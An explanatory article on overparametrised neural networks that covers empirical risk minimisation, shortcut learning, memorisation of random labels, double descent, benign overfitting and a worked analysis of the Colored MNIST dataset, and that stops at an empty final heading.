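# Why overparametrised networks do well on in-distribution tests and fail out of distribution

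## In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train the network by giving it examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "cow" or "camel", while a program adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. Many modern networks are overparametrised, which means that they have enough parameters to fit every training example, even the ones with wrong labels. Such a network usually does well on new examples of the same kind, although classical statistics gave reason to expect that it would overfit, meaning that it would reproduce its training examples and do badly on all others. It often does badly when the kind of example changes, for instance when the photographs come from another country or camera.

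A distribution gives the probability of each combination of input and label. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one, such as one where a correlation in the training data is absent or reversed. Many papers call an ID test an "i.i.d. test" (independent and identically distributed).

### Training a network

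It helps to think of a classifier as two parts. The feature extractor takes the input, say the pixels of a photograph, and turns it into a list of numbers. Each number responds to some property of the picture: a patch of green, a curved outline. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the extractor as $\Phi$ and the last layer as $w$, so that the whole network is $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. The split has practical uses. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that retraining the last layer alone amounts to logistic regression, an old and cheap statistical method, on features that the rest of the network already computes.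 (The literature uses "feature" both for a property of the input and for the number inside the network that tracks it. The context nearly always makes clear which.)

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, the loss. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A network that gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cow incurs a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. As *The New Associationism* (2026) describes it, the method follows the direction in which small changes to the parameters reduce the loss most. One step looks like this:

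$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes that direction for all the parameters at once, even in very large networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes training as a loop of four operations, repeated many times: compute the outputs, compute the loss, compute the gradient, and update the parameters.

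The quantity that ordinary training drives down is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the practice of minimising it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM pools all the examples, regardless of which source each came from. The empirical risk also doesn't depend on which property of a photograph led the network to the right label.

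A low training loss is weak evidence of success, since a network that had memorised its training labels would have one too. Practitioners therefore hold some data back. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) gives a typical split of 10,000 examples into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Gradient descent fits the parameters to the training set. Practitioners use the validation set to choose settings that gradient descent does not choose, such as the size of the network. They use the test set only once, at the end, to evaluate the finished model.

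The division is normally random, which makes the test an ID test. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate a drawback of this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two distributions more alike, but it also discards the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

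### Two kinds of risk

The ID risk of a network is its expected loss on a new example from the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this number exactly, because nobody knows $P$. A test set estimates it well, though. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives the standard guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate exceeds the measured one by less than

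$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is now the number of test examples. For 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence that comes to 3.9 percentage points, and for 10,000 examples to 1.2 points. The size of the network does not enter into it. What does matter is that the test examples had no part in choosing the network. The same argument fails for the training set, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, because the network depends on those very examples.

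OOD risk takes more care to define, because "a different distribution" could be any distribution at all. The usual approach starts from environments. An environment is a set of data that someone collected under one set of conditions: one hospital, one country, one camera, one year. (Some papers say "domain".) Each environment $e$ has its own distribution and so its own risk $R_e(f)$. Arjovsky and colleagues define the OOD risk as the worst of these over a stated set of environments $\mathcal{E}$:

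$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Much depends on which environments $\mathcal{E}$ includes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow hypothetical ones, including those where the Sun has been switched off. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that too large a set makes the task impossible, because it will include environments with arbitrary labels, while too narrow a set may leave out the change that the model meets in use. For applied work, Zhao suggests that the plausible set may come from known hospitals, regions, time periods or groups of users.

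A hypothetical example shows how the choice of $\mathcal{E}$ can change which rule is better. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two collections of photographs of cows and camels, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Suppose that the camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and that each remaining animal stands on the other kind of ground. A rule that answers "cow" for green ground and "camel" for sand is then wrong on 20% of the pictures in one collection and 10% in the other. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's outline is wrong on 25% of pictures everywhere, because many of the animals are far away or half hidden. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains only these two collections, the ground rule has the lower worst error, 20% against 25%. If $\mathcal{E}$ also contains a third environment, with all the cows on beaches and all the camels on grass, the ground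 rule's worst error rises to 100% while the outline rule's stays at 25%.

So "the correct OOD solution" is undefined until someone specifies which changes the model should be robust to. Neither the training data nor the mathematics determines this. A conservation group counting cows in photographs needs a model that still works when the ground changes. A land surveyor sorting the same photographs by terrain needs one that still works when the animal changes, so a rule based on the animal's outline would be wrong for the surveyor.

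### The cow on the beach

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, on photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows at the seaside, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, its closest tag was "mammal".

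The intended feature, also called the core or invariant feature, is the property that the designers want the prediction to rest on, which in this example is the animal's shape. The shortcut feature, often called the spurious feature, is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in the OOD data, here the grass. A conflicting example is one in which the intended and shortcut features point to different labels. For a network that classifies animals as "cow" or "camel", a cow on a sandy beach is a conflicting example because its shape points to "cow" and the sand points to "camel".

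A picture in which the animal and the ground conflict can show which of the two a network relies on more. For example, a network's extractor might output 0 or 1 for each of four features: grass, sand, a cow's outline and a camel's outline. Grass and a cow's outline count towards "cow", and sand and a camel's outline count towards "camel". If the last layer gives the ground a weight of 2 and the outline a weight of 1, a cow on grass scores 3 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". A cow on sand scores 1 for "cow" and 2 for "camel", so the network misclassifies it. A second network with the weights swapped also scores the cow on grass 3 to 0, but it scores the cow on sand 2 to 1 in favour of "cow". Both networks give identical scores to cows on grass and camels on sand, so no number of those pictures can distinguish them.

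In real networks, a bad choice of final-layer weights is only one cause of failure. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared the layers of networks trained on skewed data with those of networks trained on clean data, and found that the effect of shortcuts was spread through the whole network. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut feature, and the deep layers mostly by losing the intended one.

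Beery and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier does at new locations, using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. With the pictures cropped to the animal, the error rate was 8.14% at the familiar locations and 19.56% at the new ones. With whole pictures, it was 19.06% and 41.04%. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not account for the gap. The error more than doubled even with cropped pictures, which show little of the background, so differences in background may not explain the whole gap. The locations also differed in other ways, including lighting and camera type, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

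*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on ID tests and fails on OOD tests, and most later work uses this definition. The OOD failure shows that the network learned a different solution from the one people intended. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting, which happens when a rule fits the training examples and fails on ID tests, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut.

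Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules solve the original task, one based on shape, one on location and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules succeed on any in-distribution test, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. The pixel-count rule would fail on a test with objects of random size, and the location rule fails on a test with new positions. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder",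 although people often have firm expectations about it.

Networks that fail out-of-distribution tests are often generalising quite consistently, but not in the way people wanted. An image classifier may confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar" because the pattern contains whatever the network uses to recognise guitars. In one medical case, a network appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

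### The two halves of the puzzle

Overparametrised networks could fit their training data in ways that are useless on any new example, yet they usually do well on ID tests. The same trained networks often do badly on OOD tests that people find easy. A held-out ID sample measures ID error directly, to within a margin that shrinks as the sample grows, but even a very large ID sample doesn't directly measure OOD error.

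*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new environment cannot be worked out from unlabelled data without an assumption about how the data changed. This holds even for someone who knows the training distribution perfectly and knows exactly how often each input occurs in the new environment. Assuming that each input keeps its old label probabilities can give a different error rate from assuming that each label keeps its old distribution of inputs. The paper also offers a method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence on unlabelled new data. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on the shifts tested, which included corrupted images and new subpopulations, but the theorem implies that it must fail on some others.

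Networks with high ID accuracy can therefore behave very differently out of distribution. In the Colored MNIST experiment, a network classifies digits by colour instead of shape and fails when the link between colour and label is reversed. In another experiment, one hundred copies of the language model BERT had nearly equal ID scores but behaved very differently on new kinds of sentence.

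## Networks that memorise random labels: why good ordinary test accuracy came easily

Statisticians had a specific reason to expect large networks to overfit. The test-set bound doesn't carry over to the training examples, which helped to choose the network. The classical remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate network at once, and therefore for whichever one training picks. If there are $M$ candidates and $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ no candidate's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than

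$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term $\ln M$ accounts for the choice among functions that the model can make. If the model can fit any labelling of the $n$ examples with two labels, $M$ is at least $2^n$, because there are $2^n$ such labellings. The expression is then at least $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$, or 0.59. For a model with no training errors, the theory therefore guarantees at best an error rate below 59%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. More data doesn't help if the model can fit any labelling of the larger set too, because $n$ cancels.

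Real networks have a continuum of parameter settings, so the theory replaces $\ln M$ with a measure of capacity. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem, that a class has a guarantee of this kind, whatever the data distribution, if and only if its capacity is finite. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and a neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights. Textbooks therefore recommended medium-sized models, and one warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". This advice goes further than the theorem, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a model will fail on any particular kind of data.

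### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image classifiers have this much capacity. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The new labels had no connection with the pictures, so the networks could fit them only by memorising. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took at most a few times longer.

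The results below are for networks trained without regularisation, that is, without techniques that constrain a network, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
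| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters across the whole picture, did far better on the test images than the two fully connected networks. So a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on test images, but the perfect fit doesn't cause the good test accuracy.

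The larger ImageNet collection has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network trained on ImageNet with random labels fitted 95.20% of them and got 0.11% of the test images right, which is about chance level. With the true labels, its test accuracy was 59.80% without regularisation and 77.84% with it. Regularisation helps, but most of the accuracy remains without it.

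Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input values per example. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has more than eleven times as many.

Inception had the same architecture, size, images and training method in both runs, yet the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Nothing that the two runs share can explain this difference on its own, which rules out the VC dimension. Low effective capacity doesn't explain the result either. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if training could reach only a small part of what the network can express, the network could not have fitted the random labels.

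### Double descent

On the textbook view, test error should keep rising once a model is large enough to fit its training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested models well past that size. Their simplest case was a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the $N$ weights of the last layer, one per random feature. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits at increasing values of $N$.

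With few features, adding more lowers both training and test error, because the extra features capture real regularities in the digits. As $N$ approaches 10,000, training error keeps falling but test error rises, as textbooks describe. At $N = 10{,}000$, which Belkin and colleagues call the interpolation threshold, the model has as many features as examples, can only just fit them all, and has no predictive ability. Past this threshold, training error stays at zero, but test error falls again and ends up below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

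The threshold depends on the number of outputs. For a fully connected network with ten outputs, trained on 4,000 digits, Belkin and colleagues found it at about 40,000 parameters. A network with only about 50 hidden units has that many.

The peak arises because a model at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data. To pass through every point, including the mislabelled and unusual ones, it needs large, finely balanced weights. A larger model has many ways to fit the same points, some of them much smoother. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 random features, the norm of the weight vector, rescaled for the number of features, was about 695, and the curve swung widely between the points. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve was much smoother.

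Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks, including ResNets (a standard type of image classifier) and transformers. They gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained ResNets of increasing width, each for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit the noisy labels. With no added noise, test error on CIFAR-10 plateaued instead of peaking, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it peaked even with clean labels. More data can also raise test error near the threshold, because a larger training set takes a larger model to fit. Some of their translation models did worse with 4.5 times as many examples.

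Double descent is less common in practice than its fame suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues note that it often disappears when training stops at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this is one reason it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that, with enough label noise, the second descent ends and test loss rises again in very wide networks, so an intermediate width does best.

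### How training chooses among perfect fits

Among the many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, something must favour those that also work on new data. One candidate is gradient descent itself, which in linear models prefers small weights. The smallest example has one equation and two unknowns:

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

The settings (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all solve it, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent on the squared error $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$ uses the gradient

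$$2\,(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1,\, 2)$$

which always points along (1, 2) or directly against it. If the weights start at (0, 0), they can therefore only move along the line through (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2) itself. Its norm is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, the smallest of any solution; (3, 1) has norm 3.16 and (5, 0) has norm 5. Nobody asked for small weights here. They follow from the starting point and the direction of the steps. Had the weights started at (3, 1), where the error is already zero, they would have stayed there.

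The same argument applies to any linear model with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit for MNIST with a kernel method, which is linear regression on a very large set of fixed features. It fitted every training label and had a test error of 1.2%, which regularisation did not improve. So the small-norm preference explains both how a model with far more parameters than examples can still predict well and why the random-feature model has a second descent.

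The norm is much less useful for predicting which model will do better. When Zhang and colleagues first passed the digits through a wavelet filter, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The choice of features mattered more than the size of the weights, and a deep network learns its features. Belkin and colleagues say that the behaviour of gradient descent in general multilayer networks is not fully understood, although there is some evidence that it also tends towards solutions with a small norm. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the mathematics, adds that none of the results it covers show any benefit from depth.

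A rival explanation is that generalisation depends mostly on the parameter space and little on gradient descent. Simple functions may take up more of the space, so almost any search would find them first. For example, a model might have three on-off switches and output its input if all three are on and zero otherwise. Seven of its eight settings compute the constant zero. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large networks are similar, because adding parameters creates more settings that overfit but even more that fit the data in a simple way. He cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew parameter settings at random until one had a low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

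If this is right, the biases of gradient descent help networks generalise but are not necessary. The account also explains why a larger network need not overfit more. Its weak point is how to measure simplicity. Researchers often use flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the parameters change, but the same function can have a different flatness when written with different parameters. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

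Neither explanation covers wrong labels, which a network must also fit if it fits all its training data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, showed that a linear model can fit such errors with little harm to its predictions on new examples. Suppose one training label is off by an amount $\varepsilon$, and the model has $p$ irrelevant features, each randomly +1 or −1. The minimum-norm way to fit the error gives each irrelevant feature a weight of size $\varepsilon/p$. On a new example these features have new random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving an error of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$. With 10,000 irrelevant features, that is 1% of the original error.

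Bartlett and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens in linear regression with the minimum-norm fit. Up to constant factors, the noise adds to the expected squared error an amount equal to the noise variance times

$$\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}$$

Here $k^*$ counts the directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and $R_{k^*}$ is the effective number of remaining directions, where they vary little. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01, so the model has memorised all the noise with almost no increase in test error. With 10,000 weak directions, the sum is 0.11. The weak directions must also have little total variance, or they will absorb part of the real signal as well as the noise.

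These conditions can be narrow. For infinite-dimensional data with a fixed distribution, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink at almost exactly one rate. They must shrink slowly enough to leave many low-variance directions, but just fast enough for the sum of the variances to stay finite. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that for other kinds of minimum-norm fit, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian. In real networks, memorising noise usually does some harm. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily, although the networks always fitted the training set perfectly.

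### Wilson's objection and a reply

Wilson argues more broadly that none of this is peculiar to deep learning or needed a new theory. He reproduces benign overfitting with a degree-150 polynomial, penalising the coefficients on higher powers of $x$ more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with its low powers and uses the high ones only when needed, yet it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the results of the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. Double descent also predates deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to work on simple learning machines from 1989 onwards.

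As for theory, Wilson points to a bound that differs from the classical one in a single term. Before seeing the data, one gives each candidate $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. The gap between true and training error is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If all $M$ candidates get equal weight, this reduces to the classical bound. If candidates with short descriptions get more weight, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the compressed network's length in bits times $\ln 2$, and the number of candidates no longer matters. With 50,000 training examples, a network that made no training errors and compressed to 10,000 bits would have a true error rate below about 26%, with 95% confidence. A network that had memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes would typically need at least 166,000 bits, because each label carries 3.3 bits of information.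 Its bound would be above 100% and therefore uninformative, which is the right result for random labels. For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 error. He does think deep networks are unusual in other ways, above all in learning their own features.

Sterkenburg and colleagues replied in August 2026 that such accounts are incomplete. The classical theorem concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models and holds whatever the world is like, whereas the newer accounts concern the simplicity of an individual model, and no theorem shows that simpler individual models predict better. Which model counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. The bound that Wilson uses is valid for any choice of weights, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the data. They also cite Teney and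 colleagues (2025), who found that a preference for simple functions suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Wilson's bound can certify a particular trained network and, unlike the VC dimension, can separate true labels from random ones. It doesn't explain why photographs of cats and trucks should allow a compressible solution. Wilson answers that real-world data tend to have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that this may be so but want an explanation of why, perhaps a separate one for each kind of data.

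### One distribution throughout

All of these results assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Belkin and colleagues state this when they define test risk, Bartlett and colleagues measure error on a fresh draw from the training distribution, and the true error in Wilson's bound is an average over that distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption substantial, but add that their debate is not about it.

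The equation with two unknowns shows how weights can be right on every ID test example and wrong out of distribution. Suppose the second input in the training data is always twice the first, and the label is always five times the first. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) then all give the correct answer on every training example and every ID test example. Now suppose the second input was only a shortcut feature, and it drops to zero in a new environment. For the input (1, 0), the correct answer is still 5, which the weights (5, 0) give. The minimum-norm weights (1, 2), which gradient descent finds when starting from zero weights, give 1.

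## Colored MNIST: a network that reads colour instead of shape

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of red and green handwritten digits. A network trained on it in the ordinary way does well on the training data but worse than chance in a test environment where the link between colour and label is reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues made the dataset to test a new training method, which scored 66.9% in that environment. They chose every probability in the dataset, so we can calculate how the best possible predictor would do and compare a trained network with it.

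### How the digits get their labels and colours

The task has two labels, 0 and 1. Each picture starts as a grey MNIST digit and goes through three steps:

1. The digit gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25, the preliminary label flips. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. The digit gets a colour: green if the final label is 0, red if it is 1. With probability $p$, the colour then switches to the other one.

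The switching probability $p$ is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

A handwritten 3 has the preliminary label 0. If that label flips to 1, the digit will probably be red in the training environments. A network that goes by shape answers 0, which counts as an error, while one that goes by colour answers 1, which counts as correct. The colour depends on the label after the flip, so it carries information about the flips that the shape lacks.

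According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), each training environment has 25,000 pictures of 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels. *Fishr* (2021) describes the original network as fully connected, with three layers and 390 units in each hidden layer. This network has about 306,000 parameters, or about six for each of the 50,000 pictures in the two training environments.

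### The best predictor on paper

Shape agrees with the final label unless the label was flipped, so a rule that uses shape alone is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses colour alone is right 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second. It is therefore right 85% of the time on the pooled training data, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

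The flips and the colour switches are independent, so the shares of the four possible cases follow by multiplication.

| Case | Share of pooled training data | Share of test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both point to the label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour points to the label | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape points to the label | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither points to the label | 3.75% | 22.5% |

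The two middle rows are the conflicting examples. In training, colour is right in almost two-thirds of them.

A predictor can also combine the two features. The log-odds of a label are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other label. For colour and shape they are

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10$$

The log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add up. When colour and shape indicate the same label, the total is 2.83, or a 94% probability for that label. When they conflict, colour outweighs shape by 0.64, or a 65% probability for the label that colour indicates. The best possible in-distribution predictor therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates, and is right 85% of the time. It uses shape only to adjust its confidence.

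The cross-entropy loss gives the same ranking. On the pooled training distribution, the lowest expected loss is 0.56 with shape alone, 0.42 with colour alone and 0.35 with both. In the test environment, the predictor that achieves 0.35 has an expected loss of 1.38, twice the 0.69 it would have if it always gave both labels equal probability.

A network trained on only one of the training environments would still rely more on colour than on shape, because the log-odds for colour are 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, both above the 1.10 for shape.

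Shape isn't the most accurate rule in the test environment either, where a rule that read the colours backwards would be right 90% of the time, against 75% for shape. But the backwards rule would be right only 10% of the time in the second training environment. Judged by their worst results across the three environments, the colour rule and the backwards rule both have an error rate of 90%, and the shape rule has one of 25%. Shape is the correct OOD solution because the designers want one rule that works in all three environments.

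### What trained networks do

Arjovsky and colleagues used ordinary training (ERM) for two networks, one on the coloured pictures and one on the same pictures with the colour removed. The two networks' scores are averages over ten runs. The other rows give the accuracies worked out above.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Network, coloured pictures | 87.4% | 17.1% |
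| Network, greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour rule | 85% | 10% |
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The greyscale network shows that shape is not too hard to learn. The flipped labels limit its accuracy to 75%, so a score of 73.0% means it put about 96% of the test digits in the correct half. The first network could have learned to do the same from the same digits.

The network scored 87.4% on its training pictures. No rule could be expected to score above 85% on new pictures from the same environments, because the remaining errors are random and cannot be predicted from the picture. The network must therefore have memorised some of the training pictures. The excess over 85% is about 1,200 of the 50,000 pictures.

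The score of 17.1% is also above the colour rule's 10%, so the network did not rely only on colour. If it always gave the shared answer when shape and colour agreed, it must have followed shape in about 11% of the conflicting test pictures and colour in the rest.

Ordinary training worked as intended here, because the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the pooled training data follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict. More pictures from the same two environments would only bring the network closer to that predictor, which scores 10% in the test environment. The failure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks, or on having more parameters than examples, because counting the labels for each combination of shape and colour would give the same rule.

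*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) shows how little the pooled data reveal about which rule is right. It compares Colored MNIST with a second dataset, in which colour is the intended feature. There, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape agrees 75% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% in the test environment. The pooled training data of the two datasets are statistically identical. Ordinary training scored 85% in the test environment of the second dataset, the same as a rule that uses colour alone, and 37% in that of the first. (The 37% varied by about 10 points between runs and is well above the original 17.1%, so the exact score depends on the details of training.)

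The XRM method infers environments from a network's mistakes, which tends to steer the final model away from the feature that networks learn fastest. It raised the score to 71% on the first dataset but lowered it to 57% on the second. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires knowing which feature is intended.

### A more predictive shortcut and an easier one

The result depends on how many labels step 2 flips. If it flipped fewer than 15%, shape would predict the label better than colour in training too. If it flipped none, shape would determine the label, colour would add nothing, and the best in-distribution predictor would be right in every environment.

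Networks often rely on colour instead of shape. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two situations that researchers often conflate. In the first, the shortcut improves the best possible prediction on the training distribution, as colour does in the original Colored MNIST. In the second, the intended feature determines the label, so a network could reach zero loss without the shortcut but uses it anyway. A weakness in the training data explains the first situation, but explaining the second requires looking at how networks learn.

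Much confusion comes from the name "Colored MNIST", which covers datasets of both kinds.

| Version | Labels | Shape right in training | Colour right in training | Colour in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | 75% | 85% | Right 10% of the time |
| "Inverse" version | 2 | 85% | 75% | Right 10% of the time |
| Lim and colleagues | 2 | 100% | 95% | Unrelated to the label |
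| *Learning Not to Learn* | 10 | 100% | Adjustable | Random |
| Li and Vasconcelos | 10 | 100% | Adjustable | None (grey digits) |

The third row is the version from *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026). In the last two rows, each of the ten digits has its own typical colour, and the dataset's makers control how much the colours of different digits overlap. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) recolours the test digits at random, while *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) uses the original grey ones.

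In the "inverse" version, shape predicts the label with log-odds of 1.73 and colour with log-odds of 1.10, so the best in-distribution predictor follows shape and scores 85% in the test environment as well. *Discovering environments with XRM* reports 67% test accuracy for ordinary training. Misread digits would account for only about three points of the 18-point shortfall if the network read shapes as well as the greyscale network did. Most of the rest is probably due to reliance on colour that the training distribution doesn't justify.

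*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) examined a network trained on another coloured version of MNIST, in which the label correlated strongly with shape and only weakly with colour. Of the 32 numbers the network passed to its last layer, 26 tracked colour and 4 tracked shape. The network's accuracy was 99.9% in distribution and 59.1% out of distribution.

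*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features and made one more available by multiplying its values. When each feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. Similarly, when the features were the colours of a circle and a square in a picture, an image classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive.

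In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and it is also easy to extract, since a network only has to compare the totals of the two channels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that colour accounts for about 25% of the variation in pixel values in a similar dataset, and suggests that this is why networks pick it up early. The original experiment can't show whether ease of extraction contributed, because colour predicting the labels better is enough to explain the result.

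If the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended rule does, a perfect learner will use it, so the remedy has to bring in outside information, such as which environment each picture came from. If the shortcut is only easier to learn, the intended rule already achieves the lowest possible loss, and changing the training procedure may be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to work when a single rule makes no errors in any environment, provided that the data come from many environments.

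### A small and a large network on coloured digits

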